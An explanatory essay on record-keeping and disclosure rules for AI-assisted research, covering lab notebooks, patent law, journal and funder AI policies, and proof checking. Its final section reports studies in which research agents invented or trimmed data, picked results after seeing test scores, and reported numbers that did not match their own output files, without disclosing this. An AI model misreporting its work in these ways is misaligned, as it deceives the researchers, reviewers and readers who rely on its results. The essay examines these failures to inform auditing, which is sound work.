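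Part 93 also gives researchers a reason to keep records for longer than a typical chat history lasts. It generally covers misconduct from the six years before an allegation, but that limit does not apply if the researcher reuses or cites the disputed part of her work within that period for her own potential benefit. The institution must keep the evidence it has secured for at least seven years after a case ends, unless HHS takes custody of it or the Office of Research Integrity advises otherwise.

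### Notebooks and inventors

Patent law once gave inventors an even stronger reason to keep dated notebooks. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had applied earlier. In a dispute, each side tried to prove when it had the complete idea (conception) and when it made the invention work (reduction to practice). An inventor's word alone was hardly enough to prove these dates, and InsideCounsel's *The Notebook* (2013) describes signed and witnessed laboratory notebooks as the usual proof.

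The America Invents Act changed this for applications from March 16, 2013. If two people have the same idea independently, the patent now goes to the one who files first, regardless of what is in their notebooks. But Finnegan, a patent law firm, warns that the change can mislead inventors into thinking notebooks no longer matter. An inventor who files second can still win if the other person took the idea from her. The Federal Circuit (2025), the US appeals court for patents, explained that she must prove she conceived the invention and communicated it to him before he applied.

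That case, which Sterne Kessler's *Global Health Sols. LLC v. Selner* summarises, concerned methods of making a wound ointment. It was the first such dispute to reach the court, 12 years after the law changed, so inventors evidently don't need this protection often. Crowell & Moring's *If You're Not First, You're Last* advises inventors that their own testimony about conception counts only if something else, such as a lab notebook, corroborates it, so those who do need the protection will need records.

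AI brings conception back into question even when nobody disputes who filed first. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or a research database. Only people can be inventors. A person working alone with AI must meet the same test for conception as any other inventor, which is to have had a specific, settled solution in mind, not just a general goal or research plan. She must also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise she can't later prove she had the complete idea.

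Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, specifying nothing else, and the agent proposes one. The USPTO accepts that an AI tool may generate ideas for a human inventor, but its guidance doesn't settle whether simply reading and understanding the answer counts as conceiving the molecule. Her claim to have conceived it would be much stronger if her prompts had specified the molecule's core and which part to vary. Holland & Knight (2026) therefore advises inventors to document how they shaped the invention, including by writing specific prompts. The law firm warns that if nobody can show a significant human contribution, anyone could arguably be free to use the invention.

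These records could also hurt the chemist. Manatt's *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance with New Guidance* tells litigators to assume that opponents will demand AI model logs and to prepare for them to overstate what the AI did. A reasoning transcript in which the agent works out the whole molecule unaided would be very useful to such an opponent. The Patent Office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so nobody may look at the logs until the patent is valuable enough to litigate. Some companies may decide it is safer to save as little as possible.

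### What Millikan's and Pasteur's notebooks revealed

A notebook can be most valuable when it does not match the published paper. The American physicist Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by suspending tiny oil drops between electrically charged plates and timing how they rose and fell. In 1913 he published results for 58 drops and assured readers that these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days, not a selected group.

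The historian Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in the 1970s and found that this was untrue. Millikan had measured many more drops and had written beside them that some were beautiful and others too far off to use. Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian, later counted 107 drops from the same period as the published ones.

People who have read the same pages disagree about what Millikan did wrong. The journalists William Broad and Nicholas Wade put him in a book about scientific fraud. Holton was more interested in how Millikan's conviction that charge comes in equal units guided which measurements he trusted. Franklin recalculated the charge with the drops Millikan had left out and found that it hardly changed, although leaving them out had made the result look more precise than it was. David Goodstein, a physicist at Caltech, defended Millikan, arguing that he had good reasons for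 leaving out drops, many of which he had not finished measuring.

Louis Pasteur asked his family not to show his notebooks to anyone, and they kept them until 1964. The historian Gerald Geison drew on them for *The Private Science of Louis Pasteur* (1995). In 1881 Pasteur vaccinated sheep against anthrax in a famous public trial at Pouilly-le-Fort, and let people believe he had weakened the vaccine with oxygen, his own method. The notebooks confirm that he used a vaccine his colleague Charles Chamberland had treated with a chemical, potassium dichromate, which was closer to a rival's approach. Geison considered this deception. The vaccine did work, and the molecular biologist Max Perutz published a long defence of Pasteur.

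In both cases the notebooks largely settled what the scientist had done, but people still argued about his motives. A transcript of his thoughts might have helped, but people would have had to interpret that too. Neither man expected strangers to read the pages, and Millikan might not have written such candid remarks if he had been required to attach the notebook to his paper. OpenAI similarly fears pressure to clean up its models' reasoning.

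### Which part of a run record is the notebook page?

The notebook rules are a good reason to require that a model's reasoning be kept, some reason to require that it be shown to people with a particular need, and little reason to publish it. Inspectors, courts and misconduct committees read notebooks when they have a reason to. Even then, HHS requires institutions to protect records that could identify research subjects, and institutions can give an accused researcher supervised access to the evidence instead of copies. The case for publishing all transcripts has to rest on something else, such as their value for teaching or for research on AI.

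Notebooks also record actions and measurements more than thoughts, so the closest AI equivalent is the action log. It is more complete than any handwritten page, and software can make later changes to it detectable. The K-Dense assistant that Brueckner and colleagues built also labels the evidence that a step touched a particular file. It marks the link as observed if it detected the change as it happened, inferred if another step might have caused it, and declared if the only evidence is the model's statement. People rarely make these distinctions in their own notebooks.

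But an action log often omits the reasons that help readers understand a notebook. It could show that an agent discarded 49 measurements, but not whether it did so because the instrument seemed faulty or because the results were unwelcome. The reasoning transcript may contain a remark like Millikan's, which is probably the best argument for keeping it with the rest of the record. Readers would need to treat that remark more cautiously than his, because a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

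Neither record reliably shows what the researcher made of the agent's suggestions. Muellerklein's *TRACE* points out that laboratory notebooks capture human reasoning but not the AI-generated alternatives that people accepted or rejected. Muellerklein reviewed 547 environmental science papers that used language models and found that the papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methodological decisions it had influenced. His software records who proposed each approach, whether anyone had asked for it, and whether the researcher accepted, revised or rejected it. In five projects at Berkeley, people and AI proposed decisions about equally often, and people corrected or overrode the AI's work a little over 12% of the time. Five projects are too few to generalise from, but a table of such decisions is short enough for a researcher to check and sign.

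The signature is the biggest difference between a notebook and a transcript. A scientist who signs a notebook page accepts responsibility for it, and can lose her job if it turns out to be false. A model can't accept responsibility in this way. The person who ran the model could sign the transcript, but her signature would mean very little if she hadn't read its 40,000 words. If she had the file, she could honestly sign a statement that it is complete and unedited. With a closed model, only the developer has the full file, so only the developer could sign that statement.

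A good notebook page for Ana Ruiz's counterexample would therefore be mostly her own work. She would write down the conjecture, her suggestion about joining two networks, the two lines of the search program that she corrected by hand, and how she checked the final network. She would then date and sign the page. She would attach the prompt log and the action log, with its 212 searches, much as a chemist tapes in a printout from an instrument. She could also attach the reasoning transcript, with a note that it came from the model and that she does not vouch for its contents.

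## What do journals, funders and mathematicians' bodies ask for?

If Ana Ruiz sent her counterexample to a journal, the editors would probably ask whether she had used AI and what for. They would be much less likely to ask for her prompts, and no major journal or funder has a rule requiring her to submit the agent's reasoning. The closest anyone has come is a September 2026 recommendation to AI companies, in which nine mathematicians asked only for a summary.

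### The usual rule

Journals broadly agree that an AI system can't be an author and that authors must disclose how they used one. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and similar problems, took both positions in February 2023. It reasoned that a tool can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement. Authors who use AI to write, make images, or collect or analyse data must report which tool they used and how, in the methods section or somewhere similar. Bhavsar and colleagues (2025), who compiled publishers' AI policies, record that the American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement. The statement fits mathematics awkwardly, because few mathematics papers have a methods section and it doesn't mention using AI to find a proof.

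Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The January update gave AI in publishing its own section (ICMJE, 2026). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, ICMJE asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, but doesn't require prompts or outputs. It warns that failing to disclose AI use may count as misconduct in some circumstances.

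Large publishers tend to separate help with writing from use in the research itself. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* offers a declaration for writing help, with blanks for the tool and the reason for using it, and asks for a detailed description of research use in the methods section. Nature also wants AI use described in the methods section, according to Manusights' *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from a company that checks manuscripts before submission. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* asks for more details, including the tool's version, the dates of use and, as far as possible, how other people can get access to it. An author who had used one of OpenAI's internal models would have to say that other people can't get access to it.

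*Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026), by the editors of the *American Journal of Political Science*, requires authors to report any AI tools they used, whether to prepare the manuscript or in the research behind it, and to describe the specific tasks. arXiv, the server where mathematicians post most of their preprints, has asked authors since January 2023 to report significant use of text-generating tools in line with the standards of their subject. Mathematics had no such standard yet, so the request gave mathematicians little guidance.

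Funders have made similar rules. Brazil's national research council, CNPq, issued a research integrity policy on March 6, 2026. Xexéo (2026) explains in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* that the policy requires researchers to declare their use of generative AI at any phase of a project, naming the tool and its purpose. The US National Science Foundation only suggests that applicants mention AI use in their project descriptions, according to Kennesaw State University's *AI Disclosure Requirements in Research and Publishing*.

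The European Commission asks for more. In its guidelines on generative AI in research, published in March 2024 and revised in April 2025, it advises researchers to name any tool they used substantially and explain how it affected the work. It also advises them to make their prompts and the outputs available where relevant. The guidelines aren't binding, and researchers decide for themselves what is relevant.

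### Journals that have asked for prompts or outputs

The editors of *Science* have changed their rules on AI several times. In January 2023 the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced that authors could not use any AI-generated text or figures, and that doing so would be misconduct on a par with plagiarism. The journal lifted the ban that November. Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023) quotes the new guidelines, which told authors to disclose "the full prompt used in the production of the work", along with the tool and its version.

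It is unclear whether *Science* still requires authors to disclose their prompts. Manusights, which checked some of the journal's pages in October 2026, describes detailed rules for each use of AI but doesn't mention prompts. BioRender, a scientific illustration company with a journal policy lookup tool, still lists full prompts as required. One of them may be out of date, or they may be drawing on different documents, since the *Science* journals have general editorial policies as well as separate guidelines on AI use. Authors would be wise to save their prompts either way.

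Under the rules Manusights describes, authors must report a model's name and version if the model generated or analysed data, wrote code that changes what a program does, or drafted text. They don't need to declare literature searches or language polishing. The exemption for literature searches probably made sense when a search only produced a reading list, but Ruiz's agent found a near miss in a 1970s paper and built its counterexample from it, so the search may have been the agent's most valuable contribution.

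The American Psychological Association (APA) has asked authors for the text that the AI produced, which is a rarer request. The policy that Bhavsar and colleagues recorded required authors to explain in the methods section how, when and to what extent they had used AI, and to upload "the full output of the AI as supplemental material". The policy covers AI that helped to draft a manuscript, so it may not apply when an AI finds a proof and a person writes it up.

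"Full output" has also become ambiguous. It meant the reply when chatbots were new, but for a reasoning model it could also mean the reasoning transcript, which an author who used a closed model couldn't upload. *Misleading AI guidance in psychological publishing* criticises the APA and two other publishers more generally for basing their rules on claims about language models that are oversimplified and often tied to particular products.

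The APA may have dropped the upload rule since then. Augusta University's library guide to APA Style, the association's citation system, recommends that authors keep their prompts in their own records and treats an appendix of prompts as optional. But citation advice is separate from journal policy, so the upload rule could still apply. In APA's *Publication Rights Form*, authors also warrant that they have disclosed AI use as the association's policy requires, so a false statement could be a breach of contract.

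The most demanding rule about results comes from a much smaller journal, the *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery*. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers AI that does analysis, helps report results or writes code. The editors want the full prompt that generated the results, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version. The date is useful because companies sometimes change a model without changing its name.

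Other journals ask for details only when they have a reason to. The American Society of Civil Engineers reserves the right to demand detailed information about how authors used AI. A biology journal's policy, which *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* reproduces, lets editors ask for prompts and outputs, and reject or retract a paper if its authors can't supply the output. In effect, the journal requires its authors to keep these records.

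### Does anyone check?

Few authors say they used AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two research letters, which found disclosures in 3.3% of submissions to the JAMA Network's medical journals and 5.7% of those to BMJ's journals. Among the JAMA authors who disclosed, 68% had used AI to correct or refine their language.

The true figures are almost certainly higher. About 14% of biomedical abstracts indexed in PubMed in 2024 contained words typical of language-model text. The comparison is rough, because these are different sets of papers and vocabulary can't prove that any particular author used AI. Some authors may also have used AI only for polishing that their journal said they didn't need to declare.

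Part of the problem may be that many publishers gave authors no rule to follow. In *Policies on artificial intelligence chatbots among academic publishers*, Bhavsar and colleagues found that only 56 of 162 scientific, technical and medical publishers had any guidance for authors, and 46 required disclosure. Twenty explicitly allowed AI in formal research methods and six forbade it. The other 136 did not address this use, which matters most for AI-made discoveries. Disclosure rules can be much more common at individual journals. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 96 of 100 required disclosure.

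The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) strongly urged journals to monitor whether authors follow their AI policies and to report regularly on infringements. Leading journals show little sign of doing this. According to Manusights, the *Science* journals' policies don't describe any step for detecting AI use, so the journals rely on authors to be accurate.

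*First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026) reports that *Science* worked with a company called DataSeer to check whether 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024 had shared their data, and that 69% had. The journal called this encouraging, but the other 31% apparently didn't do what its policy requires. A rule about prompt logs would be harder to enforce, because an editor can see whether a dataset is in a repository but can't easily tell whether an author has deleted embarrassing messages from a log.

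### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians began to write their own rules in 2026. By then, Scientific American was reporting that journal editors had received more AI proofs than they could vet. On June 2, a working group formed after a conference at Leiden University published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

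The declaration recommends that mathematicians include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. This would cover proof assistants and other mathematical software as well as language models, so it is broader than most journals' AI statements. The working group expected the exact form to evolve. It didn't ask for prompts, outputs or reasoning, though it referred authors to the FAIR principles, standards for making research data easy to find, obtain and reuse. According to Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, Rodrigo Ochigame, a member of the group, suggested that tool disclosure might be the easiest item to put into practice.

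Under the declaration, only people can receive credit or take responsibility for a result. They are also responsible for its citations, which is difficult because a model may combine ideas from many papers without naming any of them. The working group wants authors to look for those sources and to say openly when they can't give satisfactory credit.

One of the declaration's values is that, in principle, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. This does not require full transcripts, because the argument is the proof, and a reader can follow a complete proof without knowing anything about the model that found it. The declaration objects more to companies that announce results in press releases or blog posts without a paper, and it asks professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication.

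### The advisory group's requests to AI labs

The Leiden recommendations on disclosure are mainly for mathematicians who write papers. By September, the more urgent problem was that a company had results nobody had written up properly. OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, that a new internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company also described internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians.

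OpenAI first approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join, according to AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Its nine members are unpaid. They include Timothy Gowers and Melanie Matchett Wood, who had both contributed to the companion paper on the unit distance problem. Another member, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that AI labs could ignore the group's advice and would probably try to use whatever it said for publicity. He joined partly because he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about the labs' poor scholarship if they refused to explain how to do better.

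The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29 as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* and wrote that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them. A plurality can be less than half, and people who fill in an open survey may hold stronger views than their colleagues.

If a mathematician fully understands the proof and takes responsibility for it, the group recommends the traditional routine of a preprint, peer review and talks. It asks for details such as the prompts and "a (summarized) chain of thought" only when the people who prompted the model don't understand the result. A lab could therefore avoid publishing any of the model's reasoning by finding one expert willing to master the proof and vouch for it. The exemption follows from the group's main concern,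 which is that people should understand the mathematics.

The brackets around "summarized" suggest that the group would welcome the full text but considers a summary sufficient. It also strongly encourages labs to release other material that helps explain how the results came about, such as the model's initial output before anyone cleaned it up. This is presumably the first draft of the proof, not the reasoning that led to it, though a lab could also release a raw transcript under this heading. The draft is worth saving because the group also wants labs to have a model rewrite every proof in the style of a normal paper, without "wordy reasoning" or odd terminology.

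The group also wants a lab that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and to report how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. It asks only for a count of the failures, which is enough to estimate a success rate but not to find out why the models failed. In October, OpenAI gave roughly that number but supplied prompts and summaries for very few of its results.

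The group would prefer labs not to test advanced problems on internal models at all, and it meant all of this advice for cases where they do. Even if labs stopped, raw transcripts might still be unavailable, because companies also withhold the reasoning of the models they sell.

In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss AI and mathematical research. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends curated mathematical repositories and new publication formats that could include databases and interactive work. Prompts and reasoning don't appear in its seven top recommendations, and the organisers left publication as a possible topic for a later summit.

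### A conference with AI authors

A few venues reject the ban on AI authors. In October 2025, James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues held Agents4Science, an online conference that required an AI system as first author and used AI reviewers. Authors completed a checklist in which they placed the hypothesis, the experimental design, the analysis and the writing each in one of four categories, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI.

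This tells readers much more about the division of labour than a sentence in the acknowledgements. But the grades are the authors' own estimates, and readers would need the prompt and action logs to check them. A checklist also can't show what happened within a grade. Ruiz would presumably choose "mostly AI" for the construction of her network, and the checklist wouldn't record her one suggestion, about joining two smaller networks.

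| Body | Statement of use | Prompts or outputs | Reasoning | Checks and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE (2023) | Yes | No | No | Authors are liable for breaches of publication ethics |
| ICMJE (2026) | Yes, in the letter and the paper | No | No | Nondisclosure may count as misconduct |
| Nature | Yes, in the methods section | No general request | No | Case by case |
| Science | Yes, for some uses | Full prompts from November 2023; now unclear | No | No detection step described; editors may decline a paper |
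| APA | Yes | Full output, under a rule that may have lapsed | Not mentioned | Authors give a contractual warranty |
| arXiv (2023) | Yes, if use is significant | No | No | Moderators can decline a paper |
| European Commission (2024, revised 2025) | Yes, if use is substantial | Both, where relevant | Not mentioned | Not binding |
| CNPq (2026) | Yes, at any phase | No | No | Integrity policy provides for investigation and sanctions |
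| Leiden Declaration (2026) | Yes, in its own section | No | No | Voluntary |
| AGMAI (2026) | Yes, from AI labs | Prompts; first outputs encouraged | Summary | Labs can ignore it |

### Rules for writing help, results made by AI

Most of these rules seem to be written for scientists who did the research themselves and then had some help with the prose. The American Physical Society's policy in Bhavsar and colleagues' collection is an extreme example. It lets authors use AI writing tools only to polish, condense or lightly edit their text, and it doesn't cover cases where the tool made the discovery.

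The STM Association, which represents scientific publishers, bars authors from using generative AI to "create, alter, or manipulate original research data and results", as quoted in *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*. Its examples are photographs, x-rays and measurements, so it was evidently trying to prevent fakes. Taken literally, though, the rule would also forbid Ruiz's network, an original result that an AI created and any computer can verify.

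Some rules could discourage people from archiving transcripts. ICMJE doesn't allow authors to cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and according to Manusights, the *Science* journals don't allow citations of any source that an AI wrote or co-wrote. The editors presumably wanted to stop authors from treating a chatbot as an authority. But reasoning transcripts are also AI-generated, so a historian who wanted to quote one as evidence of how a model found a proof might need an exception.

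Xexéo complains that policies rarely specify whether prompts, logs or earlier drafts are available. He proposes labels that would record, for each part of a document, what the AI did, how a person reviewed it and how much of the process is traceable. These labels would make statements of AI use much more informative, but he designed them for text, not for mathematical objects such as a 34-point network.

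Better wording could fix many of these problems, but it would be harder to fix the mismatch between who has the transcripts and who has to obey the rules. Journals and funders can reject a paper, retract it or impose sanctions, but these penalties fall mostly on academics, who can't obtain a closed model's raw reasoning. The companies that have it don't need to publish in journals. OpenAI posted its October results on GitHub without seeking any editor's approval, and the mathematicians who advised it on the release could only make requests.

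## Does a transcript help anyone check that a result is right?

Mathematicians mostly don't need OpenAI's transcripts to find out whether the proofs are correct, which weakens their claim to them. Anyone can check a formal proof, or Ana Ruiz's 34-point network, without knowing how the model came up with it. Such results are self-certifying, meaning that they contain everything a reader needs to check them. Conclusions from experiments and data are usually process-dependent, meaning that whether to believe them depends partly on what the researcher did, including anything she tried and left out. A run record can help a great deal with process-dependent results, though most of the help seems to come from the log of what the agent did rather than from its reasoning.

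### What a proof checker settles

A proof in Lean is a computer file containing a formal statement of the theorem and instructions for deriving it. Lean turns the instructions into a long chain of elementary steps. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, regardless of how the model found the argument.

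People should still check that the proof uses no extra axioms and has no gaps that its author marked to fill in later, and Lean can list both. Confirming that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem takes more judgement. Some of Lean's conventions are surprising. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the file declares them as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives zero. A statement that overlooks these conventions may be much easier to prove than the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

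Suppose Ruiz asks her agent for a formal version of her counterexample, and the agent defines "network" so that a point can be linked to itself. Linked points must have different colours, so no colour works for such a point. A single point linked to itself would then refute the conjecture, and Lean would accept the proof. To find this mistake, Ruiz would do better to read the definition, which is probably a few lines long, than 40,000 words of reasoning. She could then try the definition on small networks where she already knows the answer.

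The transcript might still contain a hint, such as a line stating that the definition allowed self-links and made the problem easy. Ruiz would then know to check the definition. But the definition could be wrong even if the transcript contained no such line, since the model may have missed the flaw.

More than half of OpenAI's October results came without a complete Lean proof. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose can also be checked on its own in principle, but checking a long one can take a referee months. A transcript might save her some time by showing which lemma the model had difficulty with or which case it passed over quickly. She would still have to read the lemma, though, and if she found a gap, the author would have to repair the proof itself, because nothing in the transcript could replace the missing step.

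### A random number generator from 1997

Some self-certifying results don't involve proofs. ECDSA is a widely used method of signing digital messages, and the US standard for it, adopted in 2000, includes a list of recommended elliptic curves. Each curve depends on a 20-byte number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. The best story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had produced them by scrambling a joke about giving Bob and Jerry a raise.

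Claude found a more mundane answer, which Valsorda (2026) describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The method initializes a standard random number generator, drand48, with the current time in seconds. It then takes the output 20 bytes at a time, tries each batch as a seed, and discards any that don't give a valid curve. If the generator is initialized with 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, the 1,842nd seed it produces is the published seed for a curve called P-256.

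Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, confirmed it by writing his own version of the program. Coincidence is not a realistic explanation. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, or about 10⁴⁸, so someone who tried 7,000 of them for every second of 1997 and 1998 would have less than one chance in 10³⁶ of hitting a particular published seed by accident. The same method also reproduces the seeds of several curves. A sceptic can check the result by running the program, without Claude's reasoning.

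The method yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the standard contains, and Valsorda found no good reason why half are missing. Claude's transcript couldn't settle this either, because that would require a record of what people at the NSA did in 1997.

Trust in the seeds had always depended on knowing how they were chosen. Cryptographers tested the curves for known weaknesses for 25 years, but they could not rule out that the NSA had tried an enormous number of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness that only the agency knew about. The more seeds the agency could have chosen from, the more reason there was for suspicion. Valsorda mentions a hypothetical attack in which the NSA exploits about 2⁷⁰ possible choices. If it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates from each, it would have had only about 2³⁰ (a billion) choices,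 far too few for that attack. A short note from 1997 naming the generator and the starting times would have prevented decades of speculation.

### When the evidence stands on its own

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede defends scientists who use AI systems whose inner workings nobody understands. He relies on the distinction between discovery and justification. Scientists who offer a neural network's output as their reason for believing something need to know why the network deserves their trust. But scientists often use the output only to decide what to investigate, and then justify their conclusion in another way. In one of Duede's examples, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of a knot from several others. They noticed which of these mattered most to the prediction, guessed a formula, and eventually proved a theorem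 with a proof that doesn't mention the network.

Duede's argument about opaque networks also applies to missing transcripts. If the justification for a result is independent of the model, readers can check the result without seeing how the model came up with the idea.

A chemistry result from June 2026 fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI connected its GPT-5.4 model to Maria, an AI system that runs an automated laboratory for the company molecule.one, to work on the Chan-Lam reaction. Chemists use this reaction to join two molecules through a nitrogen atom, but it gives low yields with some of the sulfonamides common in medicines. According to OpenAI's *AI chemist improves reaction*, chemists reviewed the model's highest-ranked proposals and chose four to test. One proposal, which they found surprising, was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria ran 10,080 reactions for this proposal,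 and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Human chemists then repeated the comparison at the bench for 14 pairs of ingredients and got higher yields for 11 of them.

OpenAI also published what it called a rewritten version of the model's chain of thought for this proposal. In *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, sjastrzebski, who led the project at molecule.one, describes it as an abridged text of 9,574 words that marks when and how the chemists guided the model. The project leader found it "not an easy read", but also a rare view of how the model generated, revised and prioritised ideas, and it changed their thinking about what autonomous science might look like.

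These are good reasons to read the document, but they have very little to do with whether TEMPO works. The evidence for that is the 11 successful bench reactions, however good or bad the argument for adding it was. A chemist who doubted the result would want to know how OpenAI and molecule.one chose the 14 pairs, what happened in the other three, and whether she could get the same yields in her own laboratory.

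Duede's argument is much less convincing when a single agent forms the hypothesis, chooses the data, runs the tests and writes the paper. The agent's own work is then the only justification for the result, so a reader who can't see that work can't properly judge the evidence. Another team could provide independent evidence by repeating the study with new data. But that may cost as much as the original study, and readers often have to decide whether to rely on a result before anyone has repeated it.

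### Forty analyses and one result

The problem in the earlier example of 212 tests also arises with far fewer tests. Suppose a hospital asks an agent whether a new drug shortens patients' stays. The agent runs 40 analyses on different age groups, wards and ways of measuring a stay. It then writes a paper about the one that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

If the drug has no effect, a test at that level still comes out positive by luck one time in 20. A single test therefore has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the 40 tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one false positive is

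1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%. An agent that works like this will nearly always have something to report about a useless drug. Analyses of the same patients usually overlap, so in practice the chance would probably be somewhat lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

Every sentence in the agent's paper could be true, and a referee could recalculate the reported test and get the same answer. If she knew about the other 39 tests, she could correct for them. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 40 and accept a result only if it passes the resulting threshold of 0.125%, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to just under 5%. She needs only the action log's count of the tests to do this.

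Counting the tests would miss a subtler version of the problem. The agent could plot the data, see that patients over 70 on one ward went home early, and run a single test on that group. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. The agent would have run a different test if a different group had stood out by chance, so the 5% threshold is just as misleading as before. The log might show only a plot and a test. A reasoning transcript could be more informative, because it might include a remark that the over-70s looked most promising. A dated plan written before the agent opened the data would be better still, because readers could compare the analysis with it without having to interpret the agent's motives.

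### What gets lost between the run and the paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is the best-known test of whether process records help an auditor. It examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine learning research and write papers about it. The researchers invented a puzzle so that it couldn't have been in the underlying language models' training data. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether the row was acceptable. The systems had to develop a program to classify new rows.

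In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the data used for the final test. Even a perfect method should then score only about 80% or 70%. Yet in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100%. In these runs it had cut down the supplied data or made up easier data, rather than training on the test data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory also invented a dataset in one run. Its log recorded that this was to speed up training or prototyping, but the paper didn't disclose the substitution.

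Another experiment tested how the systems choose which results to report. Machine learning researchers are supposed to choose a method using training and validation data, and to keep the test data for one final assessment. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate projects ranked from best to worst, then reversed only the test scores, so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked project before the switch, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. This is the 40-analyses problem again, because the system reports whatever did best on the test, and some of that success will be luck.

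The researchers then used an AI auditor, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to look for four kinds of flaw. For each kind, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. They gave the auditor either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| Flaw | Correct from paper alone | Correct with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
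| Inappropriate choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Best result picked afterwards | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the auditor learned almost nothing useful from the papers alone. Accuracy was much higher with logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2026 version of the study with somewhat higher figures, 53.7% for papers alone and 81.5% with logs and code.

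The improvement may be smaller for flaws that arise naturally. The two systems rarely or never leaked test data or misused metrics on their own, so Luo and colleagues planted examples by hand. For leaked data, they altered both the code and the logs so that the two matched. Accuracy rose by 34.5 points for leaked data and 24.5 for misused metrics, but by only about 15 points for each of the other two flaws.

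False alarms also limit what a journal could do with such an auditor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers have a flaw. At the overall rates in the study, the auditor would catch about 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers. Fewer than one in four of the flagged papers would be flawed. An editor could reasonably use the flags to decide which papers need a closer look, but not to reject any. A newer model might do considerably better than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

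Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code with AI-generated papers. Their results support requiring the two together, but can't show how much each contributed, because the auditor received both at once. The logs also mixed the systems' written responses with records of what they had done. The code alone may have been nearly enough to detect leaked test data, because it specifies which data the program trained on.

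Invented numbers are easier to detect. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents produce 117 computer science papers, then compared the numbers in each paper with the agent's own results files. They found mismatches in 5% of papers by Codex using GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code using Opus 4.6, and 77% by Kimi Code using K2.5. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a study by Beel and colleagues that found wrong or invented numbers in four of seven AI-written manuscripts. Newer agents may make fewer of these errors, but the gap between 5% and 77% is a good reason not to assume any particular agent is reliable.

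A reviewer who saw only the papers could easily have missed these mismatches. An automated reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading machine learning conference. When other AI reviewers could also inspect the files, the average fell by 0.85. Some of that drop may come from the change of reviewers, so the mismatches are stronger evidence than the scores. *FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, says that AI reviewers aren't designed to detect made-up citations or results. The FARS team therefore had human experts review the system's papers and also checked each paper against its source files.

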